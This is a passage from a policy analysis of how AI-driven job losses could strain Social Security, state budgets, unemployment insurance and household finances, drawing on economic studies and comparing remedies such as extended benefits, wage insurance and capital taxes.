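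Short layoffs do much less harm. Social Security's non-interest income rose in 2020, when 22 million jobs disappeared but most soon came back, and fell only 2 percent the next year.

### When output grows and taxable wages don't

Social Security can lose income without any layoffs if workers' share of the economy shrinks:

**taxable payroll = GDP × share of GDP paid to workers × share of that paid as wages × share of wages under the cap**

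Taxable payroll is only about 35 percent of GDP, according to the Trustees' 2026 figures. Each of the last three terms could fall as AI spreads.

In their 2025 report, the Trustees lowered the share of GDP they assume workers will eventually receive from 62.8 percent to 61.2 percent, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *An Actuarial Perspective on the 2025 Social Security Trustees Report* (2025). That means 2.5 percent less pay from the same output, a larger loss than in the entire slow case. The projected depletion date for the combined funds moved from the second quarter of 2035 to the third quarter of 2034, partly because of this change. Congress had also raised benefits for some government retirees, and the Trustees expected birth rates to recover more slowly.

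Employers don't pay payroll tax on health insurance premiums, so as health benefits take up more of workers' compensation, a smaller share of it is taxable, as Munnell notes.

The share of covered earnings that falls under the Social Security tax cap depends on how wages are spread. It is about 83 percent, compared with 90 percent in 1983. If a company replaces three analysts earning $100,000 each with one AI specialist earning $300,000, total wages stay the same, but the Social Security tax on them drops from $37,200 to $22,878. Medicare tax rises from $8,700 to $9,600.

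AI could also help the programme if it made workers more productive and employers paid them more. The Trustees raised their forecast of productivity growth slightly in 2026, to an average of 1.62 percent a year through 2035, although according to the explanation of their assumptions, it is too early to know AI's effect. Munnell finds the increase unpersuasive, and the Congressional Budget Office expects only 1.3 percent. The outcome depends on how income is divided between workers and owners. If AI made GDP 5 percent larger but workers' share fell from 61.2 to 55 percent, taxable payroll would still be nearly 6 percent smaller.

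### Disability claims and early retirement

Some people who lose their jobs turn to Social Security years earlier than they otherwise would. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated in *The Effect of Economic Conditions on the Disability Insurance Program* (2021) that the Great Recession led to nearly a million extra applications for disability benefits. About 42 percent succeeded, adding more than 400,000 people to the rolls. In *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs* (2002), Dan Black, Kermit Daniel and Seth Sanders found that disability insurance payments in coal-mining areas rose by 3 to 4 percent when local earnings fell by 10 percent.

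But layoffs explain only part of the programme's growth. The Trustees attribute most of the rise in disability costs between 1990 and 2010 to ageing baby boomers and to more women having the work record needed to claim. New claims, adjusted for age and sex, have generally fallen since 2010, and the Trustees say nobody fully understands why.

The disability fund could probably afford a large rise in claims. At the average benefit, 400,000 more people would cost about $8 billion a year. In the fast case, new claims would cost about $14 billion a year if they rose in proportion to job losses. The fund would also lose $22 billion of payroll tax in 2028. The Trustees expect a surplus of $48 billion that year, so the fund would still grow.

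The offices that decide disability claims are weaker than the fund that pays them. In 2024 an initial decision took more than seven months on average, and in 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. A million extra applications could add months to the wait, even if the fund had enough money to pay the benefits.

Laid-off workers can also lose disability insurance if they stay out of work for several years. To qualify, most people over 30 must have worked for about five of the last ten years. If the payroll manager never worked again after 2026, coverage would end on December 31, 2031. Credit toward a retirement pension and Medicare does not expire, and the pension is based on a person's best 35 years of earnings. Two years out of work would therefore cost the manager much less in Social Security than in the 401(k).

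Workers can claim Social Security retirement benefits from age 62, three years before most people can get Medicare. People born in 1960 or later get the full benefit if they claim at 67 and 70 percent of it if they claim at 62. Someone entitled to $2,000 a month at 67 could claim $1,400 a month at 62 and would have received more in total than by waiting until the age of about 78 and a half.

Late-career layoffs often lead to early retirement. Sewin Chan and Ann Huff Stevens found in *Job Loss and Employment Patterns of Older Workers* (2001) that workers who lost a job at 55 were 20 percentage points less likely to be employed four years later than similar people who had kept theirs. In 2009, Courtney Coile and Phillip Levine predicted that high unemployment would push almost 50 percent more people into retirement than falling share prices would keep at work.

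If half a million displaced people claimed at 62 in the fast case, the retirement fund would pay about $8 billion more a year and run out less than a month sooner. Their lifetime cost to the fund would be about the same as if they had waited, because their monthly pensions would stay lower, but the extra payments would come when the fund had the least money to spare.

### A better federal budget with weaker trust funds

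Federal finances as a whole could improve while these funds weakened. Dynan and colleagues reached that result with four illustrative scenarios for the next thirty years, but did not estimate how likely each one is.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer workers | Who receives the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years, compared with current projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
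| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | Lower by 39 percent of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | Lower by 49 percent of GDP |
| Jobs disappear and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The top fifth | Lower by 49 percent of GDP |
| Owners of capital win | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the top fifth | Lower by 49 percent of GDP |

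One analysis starts from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056, then applies the office's own estimates of how faster growth changes revenue, spending and interest rates. Even in the scenario with the largest job losses, debt would rise to about 126 percent of GDP, which is 49 points below the projection but still above the 2026 level.

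In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages. Higher revenue contributes 2 points, and the effects of growth and interest rates on existing debt account for the other 7. Dynan and colleagues warn that the gain may be "at least partly illusory", since Congress has usually kept revenue and much of its spending roughly stable as a share of GDP.

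The second scenario does better than the first because the top fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The third has the same output and division between wages and profits as the second, so Dynan and colleagues gave it the same result without estimating it separately.

The fourth scenario has twice the extra growth but no greater improvement in debt, because the gains go to capital, which the government taxes lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimated a tax rate of about 10 percent on new investments that earn just enough to be worth making, and 28 percent on existing assets and unusually high profits. They assumed the new income would be split evenly between the two kinds, which gives an average rate of 19 percent, and lowered that to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. If the income had instead gone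 to both workers and owners in the top fifth, debt would have been 94 points lower.

A clerk earning $60,000 costs an employer $64,590, including the employer's payroll tax. The government collects about $5,000 in income tax and $9,180 in payroll tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare. If software replaced the clerk at almost no cost and the $64,590 became profit taxed at 15 percent, the Treasury would collect about $9,700, but none of it would go to the trust funds.

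| | With the clerk | With software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fund | $5,000 | $9,700 | +$4,700 |
| Social Security and Medicare trust funds | $9,180 | $0 | −$9,180 |
| Whole government | $14,180 | $9,700 | −$4,480 |

The government as a whole loses revenue on this one job, and extra growth elsewhere has to make up the difference. Dynan and colleagues leave this shift out of their estimate, suggesting that it might be small because displaced workers may pay income tax at a rate close to the one on capital. The clerk's income tax rate is close to the capital rate, but the payroll tax is nearly twice as large as the income tax.

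The debt projections also don't show the trust funds' shortfall. Budget law requires the Congressional Budget Office to assume that Social Security will keep paying full benefits after its reserves run out, as if the government borrowed the money, which existing law doesn't allow. Retirees could therefore face a benefit cut of more than 22 percent even in a decade when the national debt is lower than expected.

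One of the three assumptions behind the fourth scenario's result is that output grows as if no workers had left, because machines fully replace them. GDP is 9 percent higher after ten years and 35 percent higher after thirty. If output were lower, revenue would be lower too. Dynan and colleagues note that the wealthy save much of their income, so demand might not keep up with what the economy could produce, but they don't examine this further.

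The tax rate on capital matters just as much. Raising it from 15 to 25.9 percent in the calculation lowers debt by 45 points of GDP, or about 4 points for each point of tax. If companies and investors paid only 10 percent, the reduction would shrink to roughly 28 points.

The third assumption is that change is gradual. In their most disruptive scenario, the economy loses 6 percent of its workers over thirty years, the same pace as the slow case's 2 percent over ten, so that scenario is of little help in judging the faster cases. At their rate of growth, AI would have made the economy about 1 percent larger by the end of the first year of the fast case, while taxable payroll would have fallen by 10 percent.

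### The disputed remedies

Merging the retirement and disability funds would postpone the first benefit cut from 2032 to 2034 without new money. After that, the program would need more revenue or lower benefits. The Trustees estimate that an immediate rise in the payroll tax rate from 12.4 to 16.65 percent would keep Social Security solvent for 75 years, as would an immediate 25.2 percent cut in benefits. The higher rate would add $2,550 a year to the tax on a $60,000 job, split between worker and employer. The employer's share would give companies another reason to replace workers with software.

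Raising the earnings cap would avoid that for most jobs. If 83 percent of wages are under the cap now, taxing the rest would bring in about 2.5 percent of taxable payroll. This roughly matches the 2026 gap but is little more than half of the 4.42 percent that the Trustees say the programme needs on average over 75 years. The gain would be smaller if high earners received bigger pensions in return or took more of their pay in untaxed forms. Raising the cap would work well if AI concentrated wages among a few specialists, as in the example of the three analysts, but would do little if the money went to shareholders.

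General tax revenue could fill any gap, as it already does for Medicare's coverage of doctors and drugs. Congress also used it to repay Social Security's trust funds for the cut in workers' payroll tax in 2011 and 2012. In the fast case, replacing Social Security's lost payroll tax would take about $149 billion in 2028, on top of the shortfall the Trustees already expect.

Dynan and colleagues go further and consider abolishing payroll taxes, which would make employing people about 15 percent cheaper. They object that Social Security and Medicare are politically well protected because people regard the benefits as earned. A programme funded by general taxes would have to compete for money with defence and everything else in the budget.

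Another proposal is for Congress to lower the ages for full Social Security and Medicare benefits if jobs became permanently scarce, so that older workers would leave and make room for younger ones. This would help the job market at the trust funds' expense. For Social Security, it would also reverse a decades-long increase in the full-benefit age, which Congress adopted to save money.

In the fourth scenario, income shifts to capital, so taxing capital more heavily is the most direct response. Dynan and colleagues list higher rates on profits and investment income, a tax on wealth, a tax on consumption above a certain level, and taxes on computing power or AI use. Higher taxes on capital would discourage saving and investment, and companies can move profits abroad. A federal wealth tax might be unconstitutional, and a tax on AI would require a legal definition of an AI company.

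Any of these taxes would help Social Security and Medicare only if Congress dedicated the revenue to those programs. In 2010 Congress created a 3.8 percent tax on high earners' investment income and called it a Medicare contribution, but the revenue goes to the general fund.

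## How one failure could cause another, and how quickly government has responded

The same layoffs would strain several of these institutions at once, and trouble in one could spread to another. A household whose unemployment benefits run out may stop paying its mortgage. A state that cuts staff to balance its budget adds to unemployment claims. Economists have measured a few of these links, but others are only plausible.

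### From unemployment benefits to mortgages

Hsu, Matsa and Melzer (2014), in *Positive Externalities of Social Insurance*, studied the best-known link, between unemployment benefits and missed mortgage payments. They used a Census Bureau survey of 64,922 households with mortgages, covering 1991 to 2010. Over roughly those years, states raised their maximum benefits by anywhere from 22 percent in Florida to 174 percent in New Mexico. The researchers tested whether laid-off homeowners missed fewer payments where benefits rose more, using homeowners who kept their jobs as a comparison.

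A layoff raised the share of homeowners who missed a payment by about 6.5 percentage points. Raising the maximum unemployment benefit by $3,600 prevented 13 percent of that increase, according to *Home security* (2018), an American Economic Association article on the published version of the study. Higher benefits made no difference to homeowners who kept their jobs, which suggests that the benefits themselves prevented the missed payments.

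The Great Recession provided another test, because in May 2009 some states offered 20 extra weeks of unemployment benefits and others offered 53. Each additional $3,600 in benefits prevented nearly 15 percent of the rise in missed mortgage payments. The extra weeks averted an estimated 1.3 million or more foreclosures between 2008 and 2013, two-thirds more than the government's two main foreclosure programmes combined. Benefits helped even owners who owed more than 120 percent of their home's value, which fits Ganong and Noel's finding that lost income, and not negative equity alone, causes most defaults.

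These estimates may be too high. Kessler (2019), in *Does Unemployment Insurance Stabilize the Housing Market?*, noted that many states tie their maximum benefit to average wages, so benefits rise fastest where the economy is doing well and laid-off people cope better anyway. Adjusting for this shrank the estimated effect by nearly 65 percent for ordinary benefits and by 42 percent for the extra weeks. Neither remaining effect was statistically different from zero. Cutting the estimate of 1.3 million foreclosures by 42 percent would leave about 750,000, but the true number could be much smaller.

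Evidence from the pandemic supports the link for other kinds of debt. Flamang and Kancherla (2022), in *Unemployment Insurance as a Financial Stabilizer*, used credit records for 2 percent of American households. Before 2020, counties with higher unemployment had more overdue loans. While the emergency benefits lasted, that relationship weakened by 50 percent for car loans and 66 percent for credit cards. In the summer of 2021, 26 states left the emergency programmes early, mostly for political reasons. About four months after a state left, the relationship had returned to roughly its old strength. Flamang and Kancherla estimate that the benefits prevented 59 percent of the months of missed payments that would otherwise have occurred. Pauses on mortgages and student loans also left people with more money for car and credit card payments, although those pauses applied in every state.

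Unemployment benefits also affect people who still have jobs. Hsu and colleagues found that credit card companies offered limits about $1,700 higher where maximum benefits were $3,600 higher, presumably because they expected fewer defaults. A state that cut benefits to refill an empty unemployment fund might therefore make credit scarcer for its workers. But in a model by Arslan, Degerli and colleagues, people who expect generous benefits save less and take on bigger mortgages, which leaves households and banks more exposed in a recession. This is a stronger argument against permanently high benefits than against extra weeks during a crisis.

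In the recession-speed case, about a million extra mortgages would fall three payments behind. If Congress added 26 weeks of unemployment benefits at the current average of $492 a week, it would prevent about a third of these delinquencies, assuming Hsu and colleagues' estimate, adjusted for inflation, applies to these loans. With Kessler's correction, it would prevent about a fifth.

### From lost insurance to missed rent

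*Prevalence and Risk Factors for Medical Debt* (Himmelstein, Dickman and colleagues, 2022) followed adults from 2017 to 2019. People who lost their health insurance had 1.63 times the odds of acquiring medical debt. People who acquired medical debt had about twice the odds of becoming less able to pay their rent or mortgage, and about three times the odds of eviction or foreclosure. These associations may not be causal, because illness can cause both the debt and the missed rent, and the survey couldn't always establish which came first.

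Moon, Linton and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,515 adults three years in a row for *Housing Instability Following Medical Debt Exposure Among US Adults, 2023 to 2025*, and matched people with similar incomes, savings and past housing problems. Trouble with medical bills in 2024 raised the chance of housing trouble in 2025 by 7 percentage points. Most of the housing trouble was difficulty paying rent, and only 15 people in the sample lost their homes.

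The two studies together imply that losing insurance would rarely lead to housing trouble through medical debt. About 15 percent of uninsured adults have medical debt, compared with 10.5 percent of those with private insurance. If losing insurance put another 5 percent of people into medical debt, and 7 percent of those people then had housing trouble, that would affect only about 5,000 of the 1.0 to 1.6 million uninsured workers in the recession-speed case.

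Losing help with premiums could do more damage than medical debt. *The effect of health insurance on home payment delinquency* (Gallagher, Gopalan and Grinstein-Weiss, 2019) compared households just above and just below the income at which Marketplace credits begin, in states that had not expanded Medicaid. The two groups were otherwise nearly identical, which makes this stronger evidence of cause. Eligibility for the credits cut missed rent and mortgage payments by about 25 percent but raised the share of people with insurance by only about 6 percent, so some of the gain may have come from lower premiums for people who would have bought insurance anyway. The result applies to households near the poverty line, so it is more relevant to a clerk whose benefits have run out than to a manager with savings.

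### From state budgets to further layoffs

After the Great Recession, states cut nearly $3 of spending for every $1 of new revenue they raised, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. They cut services by $290 billion, and spending cuts made up 45 percent of the measures they used to balance their budgets. Federal aid and reserves covered much of the rest. The Economic Policy Institute calculated that the 2009 Recovery Act gave states $106 billion, about a quarter of the state and local shortfall.

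These cuts came late. State and local governments added 131,000 jobs in the recession's first year, according to the Center for American Progress, while private employers were laying people off. States where spending fell by 10 percent had unemployment about 0.4 percentage points higher, but deeper recessions also lead to larger cuts, so this comparison is weak evidence that the cuts raised unemployment.

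Clemens and Miran (2010) compared states that have strict balanced-budget rules and cut spending mid-year with states that face the same shortfall but can wait. They estimated that each dollar of mid-year cuts reduced a state's income by $1.70, and that avoiding $25,000 of cuts saved one job. Their published 2012 version put the income effect much lower, at about 40 cents.

In the recession-speed case, the sample state with 3.6 million jobs would be short $3.3 billion a year if its revenue fell as steeply as it did after 2008. If it closed 45 percent of that gap by cutting spending, the cuts would total $1.5 billion. The 2010 estimate, in today's prices, implies that these cuts would eliminate about 38,000 jobs, on top of the 216,000 already lost to AI. If the job effect shrinks along with the income effect, the figure is about 9,000. The cuts would therefore worsen the first wave of layoffs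 by about 4 to 18 percent, which is serious but not a self-reinforcing spiral.

### The chain in order

| Link | Best estimate of its size | Delay | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller unemployment benefits lead to missed loan payments | $3,600 less in maximum benefits adds up to 15 percent to the rise in missed mortgage payments | About four months, for cards and car loans | Measured, size disputed |
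| Loss of health subsidies leads to missed rent and mortgage payments | Eligibility cuts missed payments by about 25 percent | Unclear | Measured, near the poverty line |
| Medical debt leads to housing trouble | 7 percentage points | About a year | Association |
| State cuts lead to other layoffs | 4 to 18 percent more lost jobs in the example | About a year | Measured, size disputed |
| Fewer privately insured patients lead to hospital layoffs | None | Probably months | Plausible |
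| Departing visa holders sell homes and lower local prices | None | Probably months | Plausible |
| Falling home and office values lead to school cuts | None for AI | Years | Plausible, with partial support from places that lost factories |

The next table puts the recession-speed case in order, assuming that layoffs begin in mid-January 2027 and Congress does nothing.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
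| End of January 2027 | The first workers lose employer health insurance, and state income tax starts to fall soon afterwards |
| Mid-March 2027 | The first H-1B workers reach the 60-day limit |
| April to June 2027 | The unemployment funds of Texas and then New York run out, and both states borrow |
| July 2027 | The first workers use up 26 weeks of benefits, and new state budgets take effect |
| October to December 2027 | Workers with savings like the payroll manager's miss their first mortgage payment, and then their third |
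| Early 2028 | State and local employment starts to fall, if the delay is the same as in 2008 |
| Mid-2028 | Unemployment passes 8 percent nationally, and many more counties begin to qualify for the Medicaid exception |
| End of 2028 | Ten million jobs are gone, and unemployment is near 10 percent |
| Early 2029 | A typical state uses up its reserves, if revenue falls as it did after 2008 |
| Autumn 2031 | Medicare's hospital fund runs out, followed by Social Security's retirement fund in early 2032 |

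July 2027 would be the most important month. Some states add extra weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 6.5 percent, but that would not happen until about November, and a typical state would not meet the standard test at all. Extra weeks would therefore depend on a vote in Congress within about six months of the first layoffs.

### How fast Congress acted in 2008 and 2020

The table counts days from January 1, 2008, the start of the month when the Great Recession's job losses began, and from March 13, 2020, when President Trump declared a national emergency.

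| Help | 2008: law | 2008: first payments | 2020: law | 2020: first payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for most households | Day 43 | Day 118 | Day 14 | About day 29 |
| Extra unemployment benefits | Day 181 | About day 200 | Day 14 | About four weeks |

In 2008, Congress responded to a weak economy with tax rebates well before it passed any measure specifically for the unemployed. The committee of economists that dates recessions did not announce this one until December 2008, eleven months after job losses began. Congress passed its large package, the Recovery Act, two months later.

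The 2020 response was much faster at the start than later, when millions of people were still out of work but the emergency no longer felt new. After the $600 weekly supplement lapsed in late July, Congress took five months to agree on a smaller one. Evermore recounts that by October the House had passed a $2.2 trillion package, the White House was offering $1.8 trillion, and the Senate's Republican leader wanted about $500 billion.

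Some help starts without a vote in Congress. Laid-off workers can claim ordinary unemployment benefits, food assistance and Medicaid under existing law, although the new work rule weakens Medicaid's protection. States can borrow to keep paying unemployment benefits, and income tax bills fall when incomes do. But only Congress can pay for COBRA premiums, raise the federal share of Medicaid costs, send money to state budgets or refill Social Security's trust funds.

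Benefits could start automatically in more cases. Anthropic says the existing triggers for extra weeks "can fire late and unevenly" and suggests considering a uniform national trigger. Flamang and Kancherla list similar proposals that the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and John Coglianese made before the pandemic, including full federal funding and an end to the rule that compares unemployment with earlier years. Ending that rule would matter most if the lost jobs never returned.

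### Why displacement might draw a slower response

In March 2020 it was clear that the pandemic had closed businesses, and few people blamed workers for losing their jobs. If AI displaced workers, the cause could be less clear. Employers might cut jobs over several years, each giving its own reasons. Economists would argue about whether AI, interest rates or past over-hiring was responsible, as they already do about falling employment among young programmers. Output and share prices might be rising, so the usual signs of a recession would be missing.

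Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a review of policy proposals, reports that AI's effects on work were barely on the federal agenda until 2026. It attributes this partly to a strong economy, low unemployment and the difficulty of telling what AI was doing to jobs. The China shock is a longer precedent. Congress responded to it mainly by expanding Trade Adjustment Assistance, a 1962 programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, but let the programme stop accepting new workers in 2022.

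Public worry could make government respond faster this time. About three-quarters of American adults fear that AI will eliminate jobs, according to Brookings' average of polls, whereas most people had not seen Chinese imports as a threat to jobs before the factories closed. But worry doesn't settle what to do, and help isn't guaranteed even when many voters are affected.

The enhanced Marketplace credits expired in December 2025, a date Congress had known since 2022. Democrats forced a government shutdown in October 2025 but did not win the three-year extension they wanted. Enrolment fell from a 2025 high of 24.2 million to 19.2 million, according to NPR's *5 million have dropped ACA insurance* (2026). KFF reports a smaller drop of 13 percent, measured from a lower 2025 count. More than half of enrollees live in districts represented by Republicans, whose party let the credits lapse. Several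 insurers, including Cigna, have said they will leave the Marketplace in 2027, so people who lose their jobs that year will have fewer plans to choose from.

### The dispute over repair

In 2026, policymakers and commentators disagreed about whether to strengthen general programmes, create new ones for AI, slow AI's spread or leave the adjustment to the market.

Supporters of general programmes argue that no one can be sure which workers AI will displace. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recalls that the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested about a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists, yet demand for them has grown. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to the wrong people, whereas unemployment insurance pays whoever loses a job. Evermore agrees, and would also rebuild the federal-state Employment Service, which helps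 people find work. The best evidence for this side comes from the record of 2020 and 2021 and the loan studies. Hsu and colleagues calculated that $250 billion of extra federal benefits after 2008 spared Fannie Mae and similar companies $46 billion in losses, nearly a fifth of the cost, though Kessler's correction would shrink that saving.

Opponents point to the same years. The New York Post's *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026), an opinion article, gives an improper payment rate of 36 percent for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the programme for self-employed people. It proposes merging 70 smaller safety-net programmes, worth $115 billion a year, into a grant that states could spend on retraining or relocation. A fixed grant limits fraud and cost, but it wouldn't grow with layoffs, which is the main strength of unemployment insurance. Much of the fraud came from building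 a new programme in a few weeks, which is an argument for preparing one in advance.

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes a compulsory scheme that would cover freelancers and others whom unemployment insurance misses. It would charge companies according to how much AI they use, so firms that automate would pay more of the cost. The article concedes that the charge could discourage small businesses from adopting AI. Officials would also have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, and employers often can't say.

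Trade Adjustment Assistance had to make similar decisions about imports, and it provides the best evidence on wage insurance, which pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference in pay. Workers aged 50 or over who earned no more than $50,000 in the new job could receive half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. A clerk who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. The payroll manager, who went from $96,000 to $72,000, would have received nothing, so a version for office workers would need higher limits.

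In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify for the scheme with those slightly too young. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The government recovered the cost through higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Anthropic, which supports wage insurance at ordinary levels of unemployment, notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The scheme also depends on there being jobs for people to accept, so it would work far better if displacement were slow than if it were fast.

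The evidence on training is mixed for similar reasons. Short courses tied to particular employers work because those employers are hiring. These courses have raised incomes substantially, while traditional government retraining has often done little, according to the studies that Anthropic cites.

Slowing AI deployment would address the layoffs themselves. Anthropic says it would support rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10 percent, as long as they applied to every company. A company that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. The evidence for slowing deployment is mostly theoretical and comes from models in which gradual change does less harm because workers have time to move. The threshold is also late, because in the recession-speed case unemployment would reach 10 percent only when nearly all of the 10 million jobs had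 gone. A rule meant to protect those jobs would have to start at 6 or 7 percent, when it would be harder to prove that AI was the cause.

Solon and Gramm reject most of this in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*. They argue that past programmes did little for displaced workers, raised costs for everyone else and slowed the movement of people into more valuable work, and that a larger safety net could idle millions. Some research supports part of their case, including studies by Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer that found longer benefits lengthen unemployment.

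The size of that effect seems to depend on how many jobs are available. When states ended emergency benefits ahead of schedule in 2021, the affected workers earned about $900 million more in total but lost about $7.6 billion in benefits, according to a study that Flamang and Kancherla cite. Some people went back to work sooner, but most of the lost income was never replaced, even though employers were struggling to fill vacancies that year.
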